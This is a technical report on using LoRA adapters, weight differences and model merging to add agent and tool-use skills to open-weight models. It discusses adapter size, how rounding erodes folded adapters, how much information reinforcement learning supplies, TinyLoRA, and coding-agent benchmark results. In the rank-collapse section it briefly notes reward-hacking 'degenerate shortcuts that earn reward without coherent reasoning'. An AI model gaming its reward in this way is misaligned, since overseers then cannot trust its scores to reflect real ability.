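# Adding agent skills to open-weight models with adapter files and model merging

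## What an adapter file contains and how it changes a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer publishes the weights once, and anyone who assesses the model, whether the developer, a customer or a public authority, normally assesses that published version. Suppose a chat model that answers questions and writes short pieces of code passes its assessment. Some months later, someone unconnected to the developer publishes a file of a few hundred megabytes. The developer's files remain unchanged, but a user who loads the new file with them has a system that opens a code repository, runs the tests and edits the source until the tests pass.

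The stranger's file is typically an adapter, a set of extra trained numbers that a program loads alongside a much larger model, called the base model. Researchers often reserve "base model" for a model that has finished its first training but has not yet been taught to follow instructions. In work on adapters, the term covers any released model that an adapter is attached to. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), reports that adapters reduce the number of trainable parameters more than a hundredfold compared with full fine-tuning, which is further training that may change every parameter of the base model. One consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough to adapt a model with 7 billion parameters, so the stranger may be an individual rather than a company.

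An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, sees the result and continues until the task is done. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools and prompts, recognises when text is a request to run a command, runs the command and feeds the output back to the model. Agent skill is the trained ability to plan, call tools correctly, check results and recover from errors over many steps of that loop.

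Developers teach agent skills in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as recorded runs of a stronger model solving a task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward scores them (for example, by whether the tests pass), and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Most people who add agent skills start from a model that already follows instructions. *Let's Fine-Tune Your Model for Function-Calling* starts from a small Google model of this kind because it has less left to learn. The lesson is part of a free course on agents from Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models. Either kind of training can change the whole model or only an adapter.

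### The formula and the size of the file

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights, and it processes text by multiplying vectors of numbers by those matrices, layer after layer. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the dominant kind of adapter, leaves each original matrix alone and learns a correction to it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by an AI company that sells fine-tuning, gives the standard form:

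W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original matrix, with d_out rows and d_in columns, and W' is the matrix the adapted model uses in its place. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The person training the adapter chooses α, a fixed scaling number. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Training then adjusts A and B while W stays frozen. Dividing by r keeps early training about the same at any rank.

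At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. The row measures how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming vector, and the column adds one fixed direction to the output in proportion to that measurement. Rank 32 allows 32 such pairs for each adapted matrix. Together they can change every entry of W, but they cannot set all the entries independently.

The saving comes from storing the two thin matrices instead of their product. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. A correction to it needs r × (d_in + d_out) numbers, which is 8,192 at rank 1 and 262,144 at rank 32. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines add this up over all the weight matrices and get about 3 million parameters at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so rank 32 comes to about 88 million. At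 two bytes per parameter, the usual precision for released weights, the files have these sizes:

| | Parameters | Size at two bytes each | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | about 3 million | about 6 MB | 0.03% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | about 88 million | about 175 MB | 1.1% |
| Adapter, rank 256 | about 700 million | about 1.4 GB | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | about 8 billion | about 16 GB | 100% |

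Whether so few numbers can do the work of full fine-tuning depends on how much the training has to teach.

An adapter is stored as a folder of two or three files. The documentation for Tinker, the training service of Thinking Machines, shows two. One is a short configuration file that records the base model, the rank, α and the matrices to be corrected, and the other holds the values of A and B. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the guide to a widely used adapter library, adds a third, a description page for human readers that the software does not need. The weight file leaves out the base model's parameters, so running an adapter also requires the base model. In the default format, the weight file contains no program. An older alternative uses pickle, a Python storage mechanism with known security holes. In both formats the adapter itself is a table of numbers, with no prompt, list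 of tools or statement of purpose.

### Three ways to apply the change

The first way is to load the adapter beside the base. For an input vector x, the software computes Wx and (α/r)B(Ax), then adds the two. The base weights don't change, so the user can switch the adapter off. One server can also hold a single copy of the base with many adapters and choose an adapter for each customer's request, which is a large part of LoRA's commercial appeal.

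The second way is to add the correction to the weights permanently. The software computes W' once for every matrix and saves the result as an ordinary model. Engineers call this merging the adapter, but they also use "merging" for combining several models, so "folding in" is clearer. The folded model runs slightly faster because it skips the side calculation, but Hugging Face warns that the file is as large as the whole base model and that the library's tools can no longer switch off or remove the adapter. Someone who downloads the file sees a complete model and may have no sign that an adapter was used.

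A publisher can also distribute the weight difference, which is the fine-tuned parameters minus the base parameters. The recipient adds it to their own copy of the base. For a model tuned with LoRA, the difference at each layer equals (α/r)BA (*From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, 2025), so an adapter is a compressed weight difference. Full fine-tuning also produces a weight difference, but it isn't factored into two thin matrices. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) uses ΔW for both kinds of released update. Researchers also call the difference a task vector. It is an array of numbers, so people can scale it or add several together.

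A full difference has as many entries as the model, but its file can be smaller if many of those entries are zero. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) describes a system for reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks in which the training machines repeatedly update the weights on other machines by sending only the values that changed and their positions. The paper cites a report of differences averaging 1.98% of a 1,024 GiB checkpoint, or about 20 GiB. Those differences are between successive versions during training, and the difference between a base model and a finished agent will usually be larger. Each one also can be applied only to the exact version from which the system computed it.

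Loading an adapter beside the base model is mathematically equivalent to folding it into the base weights. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so (W + (α/r)BA)x equals Wx + (α/r)B(Ax) for every x. But the folded weights have to be rounded to the base model's number format. In BF16, the common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are roughly 0.4 to 0.8% apart, and a correction smaller than half that gap rounds back to the old weight.

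When an adapter that makes small changes is folded into a model's weights, rounding can remove most of those changes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) describes an adapter for coding agents trained on Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. The median correction to a single weight was 1.5% of one rounding step. Folding the adapter into the BF16 weights changed only 2.6% of the entries, and about a third of the update survived, measured by its overall magnitude. The surviving part also pointed in a rather different direction from the trained update. In NVIDIA's more heavily compressed release of the same model, 7% survived. An adapter trained in the ordinary way on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain after folding. The paper's remedy is to apply the rounding at every training step, so that training optimises the part of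 the update that will remain. The resulting BF16 model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a computer's command line, against 60.7 for the base model, even though its adapted matrices differ from the originals by only about 0.003% in overall magnitude.

Larger updates lose a smaller share when folded into the base. In the same project, 7% of the update survived folding at the fifth training step and 38% at the end. A separate check suggests the problem is still common. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), which covers training models to ignore misleading hints rather than agents, compared 51 adapters loaded beside the base and folded into it, using 3,406 test prompts. Under criteria set in advance, the two forms had to give the same answer at least 99% of the time and differ by no more than two percentage points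 on each of three headline rates. Three of the 51 passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and most of the differences in the headline rates were small. Testing an adapter loaded beside its base therefore tells an evaluator a good deal about the folded version, but the evaluator should also test that version before vouching for it.

### BTL-3, a published agentic adapter

Bad Theory Labs' *BTL-3* is the model card (the publisher's description page) for an adapter that attaches to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. In the card, Bad Theory Labs says it tuned the adapter to reason, act, inspect tool results, recover from failures and stop when there is nothing to do. The intended uses include agents that work in code repositories and terminals, and long tasks that require checking and recovery. The publisher also tells users to run tool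 calls in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and to require explicit confirmation before destructive or financial actions. Users have to build these safeguards themselves because the adapter file cannot enforce them.

The adapter has rank 32 and an α of 64, so the factor α/r is 2. Its file is 933,974,032 bytes, more than five times the rank-32 figure for Llama-3.1-8B. Terom's *Qwen3.6-27B* re-uploads the Qwen team's card for the base model, which gives the layer sizes. Summing r × (d_in + d_out) over the matrices that BTL-3 targets gives about 233 million parameters, or almost exactly the published file size at four bytes each. At two bytes each, the file would be about 470 MB. The base model takes about 54 GB at that precision, and users must download it separately. The card names the exact revision of the base because the adapter was trained against those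 weights.

Apple ties adapters to model versions even more strictly. *Foundation Models adapter training*, its guide for app developers on specialising the language model built into Apple's devices, says each adapter takes up about 160 MB and tells developers to train a new one for every version of the model. The last release of the training toolkit does not work with Apple's version 27 operating systems.

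According to its model card, BTL-3 scored 88.5% on a part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that checks whether tool calls have the right form and arguments. It scored 91.2% on the subset where it should call no tool and 70.0% where it had to make several calls to several different tools at once. In coding, it scored 95.1% on HumanEval, 88.1% on 193 problems from LiveCodeBench, and 26.4% on the hard part of BigCodeBench. All of these benchmarks grade single responses, so they don't test whether the model can detect and recover from its own mistakes during a long task, which is the ability the card advertises.

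The card also gives no scores for the base model, which could already do agentic work. Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, leads with agentic coding and reports 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, and 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The only benchmark on both cards is LiveCodeBench, where the base scored 83.9 and BTL-3 scored 88.1. With 193 problems, chance alone can easily move a score by two points in either direction, and the two runs may not have used the same problems. BTL-3 shows that a file of under a gigabyte can be published and used as an agentic add-on, but it is poor evidence of how much agent skill such a file adds.

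It also helps to read the card closely because its advice can change even when the adapter file doesn't. The publisher's page recommends "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the HumanEval and LiveCodeBench scores come from that mode. FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, includes a copy of the card in *Introducing BTL-3* that discourages thinking mode because the model can repeat itself or fail to stop on some prompts. Both pages list the same checksum, a fingerprint of the adapter's exact contents.

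Bad Theory Labs, the same publisher, also offers a version for users who would rather not handle an adapter. *BTL-3 Compact* is a complete, heavily compressed model in a single 8.39 GB file, with the agentic training built in and no need for the original Qwen weights. On the publisher's private test of 100 tool-use exchanges, it got 83 right, compared with 90 for the full-precision version.

Other adapters on Hugging Face differ greatly in size and purpose. *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, by Danau5tin, is a rank-8 adapter for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning to write training jobs for smaller models. On a family of tasks left out of training, average reward was 0.399 for the base model and 0.545 with the adapter, over ten runs each. Danau5tin notes in the model card that the figures are noisy with so few runs. The much larger *Inkling-Small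 LoRA*, by deburky, has the same rank as BTL-3 but takes up 7.9 GB. Its base model has 276 billion parameters, divided in each layer among 256 "experts", sub-networks of which only a few run at a time, and the adapter adds a correction to every expert.

That larger file improved its base model very little. Training on 284 recorded conversations halved the model's error in predicting unseen conversations of the same kind, but in real sessions with tools, the base and adapted models each completed 18 of 18 runs. On a harder task, the adapted model needed two to three times as many turns as the base, and in one of three runs it used a file path that didn't exist. The publisher advises against using the adapted model in place of the base for agent work, and attributes most of the apparent progress to the model learning the phrasing of its examples.

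### Weights, harness and text packages

People can make a model more agentic without changing its weights. The simplest way is to give it a harness. For example, a chat model can run commands once someone connects it to a terminal. A score on an agent benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Alibaba Cloud note that their Terminal-Bench figure comes from a harness called Terminus-2 with a three-hour limit, while their SWE-bench figures come from an internal harness with a command line and file-editing tools.

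Written instructions can also add skills to a model. Developers now share "agent skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent opens when a task calls for them. Nothing in these packages is trained, so this report calls them "text skill packages" to distinguish them from skills held in a model's weights. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same package helps a strong model a great deal but a weak one much less, and sometimes makes the weak one perform worse than it would with no package. The weak model didn't inspect its inputs or verify its results, which the strong model did without being told to. When Lan and colleagues added these steps to the package, the weak model's pass rate rose on three benchmarks, with no change to its weights.

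Text and tools are often the sensible first choice. Apple advises developers to get what they can from prompts and tool calling before they train an adapter, given the cost of training and retraining. An adapter is worth training when prompting is not reliable enough, or when the instructions are so long that they slow every request. Unlike an adapter, a text package also lets a person read what it tells the agent to do.

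To measure what the weights contribute, a tester has to keep the harness and instructions fixed and change only the adapter. Danau5tin and deburky both compared their adapters with the unmodified base, so their small trials are more informative on this point than BTL-3's longer list of scores. Even in a fair comparison, a higher score can be ambiguous, because training can teach a model the habits of one harness. Sandha and colleagues used training examples recorded in specific harnesses, which taught their model, among other things, the exact command for submitting finished work. An adapter that had learned only this would score better in that harness without being better at solving problems. But their model also improved on a test that uses a different harness and asks for a whole repository from a written specification, so some of what it learned was more general. Danau5tin's adapter is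 more closely tied to its harness. According to its card, outside the project's own harness it is still the original Qwen model, with a strong tendency to write one kind of training job.

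## How much an adapter must store to hold a skill learned by reinforcement learning

An adapter needs enough capacity to store what it learns in training. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines argued that this is more than reinforcement learning needs, because reinforcement learning gives the adapter very little information to store.

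### One bit per attempt

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from every token (a word or a piece of one) it predicts in an example answer. A language model's prediction error on typical training text is around 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer can supply up to about 1,000 bits. Memorising the answer word for word would take that many bits, but learning the task may take far fewer.

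Reinforcement learning for language models usually works by policy gradient, which makes every token in an attempt more or less likely according to how far the grader's score was above or below the average for the same problem (the advantage). An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but the model wrote them itself, so they contain no information about how the grader scores attempts. That information comes only from the score, and a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit.

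Thinking Machines also give a formal version. The update from one attempt is G = S × Adv, where Adv is the advantage and S is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely. Given the current model and its training history, S does not depend on the reward function R. Anything that G reveals about R must therefore come through Adv:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

Here I is the number of bits of information that G contains about R, H is entropy (the average information in a quantity), and B is the number of values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is one bit. The formula does not include the length of the attempt or the size of the model.

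In one Thinking Machines experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. Each attempt provides at most one bit, so the adapter had to store at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The rank-1 adapter has almost ten times as many parameters as there are bits to store, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the adapter nearly twenty times the capacity required. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

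The figure of 2 bits per parameter came from whole networks, and adapters might have stored less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them by storing them. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a very small model, and rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

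Tan and colleagues then trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition by both methods, reaching about the same accuracy. The supervised adapter held roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement-learning adapter held 57. In another task, they planted secret two-digit codes among the training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the codes, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded. In the addition task, where the model already got most answers right, reinforcement learning did store some of the answers. The one-bit limit therefore applies to what a model can learn about answers it doesn't already produce.

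### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

To test the prediction, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. For each setting, they tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each training adjustment. The best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at a single rate would have put one at a disadvantage.

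Thinking Machines first used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. They chose Llama because the Qwen models had already been trained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a collection of harder problems. Adapters of different ranks progressed almost identically to full fine-tuning, and with both methods the model learned to backtrack and check its own work. Hugging Face later reproduced the Thinking Machines result with SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 training steps, the average reward with a rank-1 adapter followed the curve for full fine-tuning.

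The match depends on which layers the adapter attaches to. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately and contain most of the parameters. Many people used to adapt only the attention layers, but Thinking Machines found that an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter of about the same size (0.24 billion). In the storage measurements by Tan and colleagues, MLP adapters also held more per parameter than attention adapters, with 1.5 times as much on their smallest model and more than four times as much on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

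Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning in some of the supervised experiments. On large datasets, a low-rank adapter kept pace at first, then learned more slowly once it ran short of capacity. This happened sooner at lower ranks. When Thinking Machines used large batches, which average each update over many examples, performance also suffered more with adapters than with full fine-tuning. Raising the rank didn't help, so the likely cause is the difficulty of training a product of two matrices rather than a lack of capacity. Both methods worked best with small batches.

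### TinyLoRA and its 13 parameters

If 320,000 bits are enough, 3 million parameters are more than the job requires. An ordinary adapter cannot go below rank 1, so Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a smaller kind called TinyLoRA:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix W, which splits W into directions ordered by how strongly W acts along them. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest two. Each P is a random 2 × 2 matrix that never changes. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and every matrix in the model can share them, so thirteen numbers can adjust the whole network. At two bytes each, they take up 26 bytes, but using them also requires the base model and the same random matrices.

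Reinforcement learning on just 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training of the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%, and Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Memorisation cannot explain the gain, because the 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes, too few to store the answers to 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because an update with fewer bits gives a tighter mathematical limit on how much worse the model can do on new problems than on its training problems.

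The size of the improvement is less certain than the size of the file. In another set of tests in the TinyLoRA paper, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of under four points instead of fifteen. The higher starting score comes from earlier work by other researchers, who used a different set-up, so some of the fifteen points may come from the model learning to format its answers as expected. Results on harder problems are better evidence that small adapters work. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the score was 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Thirteen parameters therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, though the scores before training and with full fine-tuning also come from the earlier work.

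The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. They suggest that the necessary knowledge is already in the model and that training only has to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. *Sparse but Critical*, which compares models token by token before and after reinforcement learning, is consistent with this. The trained model behaves almost identically to the original except at a few decision points, where it mostly shifts probability between tokens that were already plausible candidates in the original.

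Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, give another reason to think the skill is largely present beforehand: they raised models' accuracy using so few graded answers that the answers could hardly have taught mathematics from scratch. They replaced reinforcement learning with a direct search. A program tries different values for the TinyLoRA numbers, counts how many problems the model solves and uses the counts to choose the next values. Across ten models from four families, with at most four numbers to set, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning. In one comparison on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which always chose their most likely next token, the search needed about 2,000 graded answers on average to pass the final accuracy that reinforcement learning reached with 101,000.

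### Failures that storage does not explain

Counting bits shows whether an adapter has room for a skill, but not whether training will find the right values. In two studies of Qwen3-8B, training often failed to find them.

*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) trained the model on the hardest DeepMath problems and changed only the adapter's rank. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) ran 216 training runs on mixed mathematics problems, covering nine ranks, four batch sizes and six random seeds (repeats that differ only in their random choices). The middle column below shows the model's accuracy in *Structure Over Scale*, from a single seed. The right-hand column shows the average gain over the untrained model in *On the Scaling of PEFT*. Both columns are for a batch size of 64.

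| Rank | Accuracy on hard DeepMath problems | Average gain on mixed mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | −0.1 points |
| 2 | not tested | 4.4 |
| 4 | 79.3% | 7.7 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 9.8 |
| 16 | 76.2% | 10.8 |
| 32 | 77.3% | 10.9 |
| 64 | 73.1% | 10.0 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 8.2 |
| 256 | 2.3% | 5.5 |

Kazakov and Javat call the drop between ranks 64 and 128 "rank collapse". The adapters that failed had the most storage, so too little storage cannot be the cause. The smaller differences among the other ranks probably mean little, because full fine-tuning in the same study averaged 73.2% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

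The collapse also depends on how the training was set up. Thinking Machines saw no collapse when it trained the same base model at rank 128, and Mind Lab's rank-256 adapters still improved the model. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for all ranks and went through the problems only once, and they accept that tuning each rank separately could move the boundary. When they raised the batch size to 128, even rank 64 fell below 10% with both seeds they tried. In its abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, *Structure Over Scale* calls the failure irrecoverable and blames degenerate shortcuts that earn reward without coherent reasoning. The November text attributes the collapse to a combination of rank, batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training, which fits the conflicting results better.

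Part of the explanation may be that a higher rank lets the model move further from where it started. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that it grew with rank. The runs were short, and the mathematical argument covers only a single-layer network.

The table also shows that Mind Lab's rank-1 adapters gained nothing on average, although the best rank-1 run was about as good as the best runs at ranks 16 and 32. Mind Lab concludes that tiny adapters have enough capacity but are unreliable to train. The best run is weak evidence for this, because the best of several erratic runs may just have been lucky. A second experiment is more convincing. Mind Lab started rank-1 adapters from the direction along which the original matrix acts most weakly, instead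 of the usual random direction. With the usual start, the model's score rose 15% at a batch size of 16 but fell 18% at 128. With the new start, it rose between 17% and 21% at every batch size. The number of parameters was the same, so a lack of storage did not cause the poor results with the usual start.

Small adapters may also need more training time. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on one GPU for less than a day. Rank-8 adapters consistently failed under those limits, and higher ranks did better. Someone with little computing power may therefore do better with a larger adapter than the bit count suggests.

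### An adapter on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Adapters also make reinforcement learning practical on models that few organisations could fully retrain. The largest example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes how the developers of SGLang, which runs open models, and Miles, which trains them, trained a rank-32 adapter on mathematics problems for 12 hours using 64 graphics processors. At the start, the model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. By the end it solved 23, and the score was still rising.

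The run had 60 steps with 64 scored answers each, or 3,840 answers in total. If each score was a pass or fail, the grader supplied at most 480 bytes of information. Some of the gain may also have come from shorter answers, because the test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, even if the model was on course for the right solution, and training used the same limit. LMSYS reports one run and no comparison with full fine-tuning, so the result shows that an adapter can improve a model of this size, but not whether full fine-tuning would have improved it more.

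### From mathematics to agents

The figure of one bit per attempt assumes a single pass or fail at the end. Agent training can use richer scores, such as partial credit or a separate mark for each step. By the formula above, a score with 16 levels supplies up to 4 bits, and 50 separate pass-or-fail marks supply up to 50. An agent that makes 100,000 attempts with 50 such marks each would receive at most 5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 6 million bits, and a rank-32 adapter about 176 million. These richer rewards could therefore nearly fill the rank-1 adapter, but only a small fraction of the rank-32 one. Thinking Machines add that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as those that also teach the model to predict what its environment will do next, could draw much more information from each attempt.

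Learning from recorded runs could need far more space. Ten thousand recordings with 20,000 tokens of model output each would contain up to 200 million bits, more than that rank-32 adapter could hold. An agent shouldn't have to memorise the recordings to learn from them, but the adapter's capacity no longer comfortably exceeds the information in the training data, as it did in the reinforcement-learning argument.

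A more serious difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same score, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This may be why the choice of base model mattered so much in Kazakov and Javat's experiments. Llama 3.1 and Apertus, another open model of the same size, stayed below 4% on the hard DeepMath problems with every adapter tested. Long agent tasks raise the same problem, because a model that never finishes a task never earns the final reward, however large the adapter. Developers can start with easier tasks or with recorded examples, but an adapter must store more to learn from recorded examples.

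Nearly all the experiments so far use mathematics problems that the model answers in a single response. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a model that controls a robot, but only to change how high the robot carries an object in tasks it can already do. kalomaze's tests in *RL Learning with LoRA* are somewhat closer to agent work. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to keep a list of names in alphabetical order as the user added more over several turns, and a rank-1 adapter was enough. In another, the model had to put shuffled sentences back into a sensible order. After 100 training steps, the adapters of ranks 1 and 4 were still improving but were well behind those of ranks 16 and 64. A third test, on longer mathematics problems, showed a similar gap, and kalomaze concludes that it is hard to predict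 how much rank a task will need. None of the three tests required the model to use a tool or recover from a failed action.

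## Adapters tested on agent tasks

Coding agents have to use tools and recover from failed actions, so they are a harder test of what an adapter can add to a model. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, ran one such test, reported in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). The researchers started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model from Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They trained a rank-32 adapter on its attention and MLP layers, using 64 graphics processors. They used reinforcement learning from the start, with no recorded runs to imitate.

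### Surge AI's coding adapter

Experts wrote the 1,700 training tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent gets a real code repository and a request for a specific change. One group of tests then checks the new behaviour, and another checks that whatever worked before still works. In the other 700, the agent works in a command-line environment and has to produce a concrete result, which a program then checks. The agent reads a detailed specification but never sees the checks on the behaviour it has to add.

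The reward for an attempt is

R = G × (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

Each F is the score on one check of the requested behaviour, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of checks. G is 1 if every test of existing behaviour passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 checks and passes every test of existing behaviour scores 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but fails one of those tests scores 0. The command-line tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so G is always 1 for them.

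The model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score, and partial credit makes this less common. Surge compared eight attempts at each task. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight would get the same score 43% of the time if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, and 66% of the time if each had a 5% chance. With partial credit, the attempt that gets furthest scores above the rest even if all eight fail. The whole run had about 13,800 attempts. By the bit count in the previous section, that is little information for an adapter of this size to store.

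Mehta and colleagues then tested the base and adapted models on six sets of tasks that Surge had not trained on. SWE-Bench Pro tasks require fixes that touch several files, and DeepSWE tasks require new features whose reference solutions add 668 lines on average. The three versions of Terminal-Bench cover command-line work in fields from data science to security. SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems and allow up to 10 hours each.

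| Benchmark | Base model | With adapter | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 439 and 474 of 731 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 35 and 49 of 113 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 60 and 73 of 89 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 1 of 74 and 8 of 66 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
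| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0 and 5 of 66 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 1 and 5 of 20 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The adapted model's scores come from one run per benchmark, several of the test sets are small, and three of the six intervals for the improvement include zero. The results are more convincing together: chance alone would produce an overall difference this large less than once in a thousand times, even though Mehta and colleagues counted Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, as one benchmark. The improvement also appears on the benchmarks released after Surge had collected its training tasks, which rules out the simplest kind of leak from test to training.

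Surge trained the adapter in a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line, and four of the six benchmarks used a similar one. The other two used different harnesses, so they better test whether the adapter learned more than how to work in its training harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which ran in Terminus 2, the adapted model solved 13 more tasks than the base model. On SWE-Marathon, which ran in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, it solved four more.

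Both of those tests have a weakness. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Surge took the base model's score of 67.4% from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, instead of running the model itself. Scores from different testers can differ by several points. On DeepSWE, for example, the base model scored 26.5% in Surge's own run and 31.0% on the public leaderboard. But a second outside tester measured the base model at 67.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and a difference in set-up would have to be unusually large to explain a gain of 14.6 points.

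The adapted model also took fewer steps, so its higher scores didn't come from taking more actions. The median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, measured against Surge's own run of the base model, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

Surge's experiment shows that an adapter can greatly improve a model's performance on agent tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same tasks might have improved it more, but Surge did not test this.

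### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on smaller models in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. A single rank-16 adapter scored almost the same as full fine-tuning. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries, which could run trial queries before giving a final answer. The adapter and the standard training method both averaged 71.6% over six benchmarks on this task. Both tasks involve several steps and real tool results, but they are short, with a limit of four actions.

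*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters with full fine-tuning, but only on mathematics rather than agent tasks. The model reviews its own attempt at a problem and writes a few points of advice. Training then moves the choices it makes without the advice closer to those it would make with it. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 73.3% after full fine-tuning, 71.7% with a rank-128 adapter and 70.0% with a rank-64 adapter. Qwen3-32B scored 82.0%, 79.7% and 78.3%, respectively. On MATH-500, a larger set of problems, the adapters scored 1.1 to 2.2 points below full fine-tuning.

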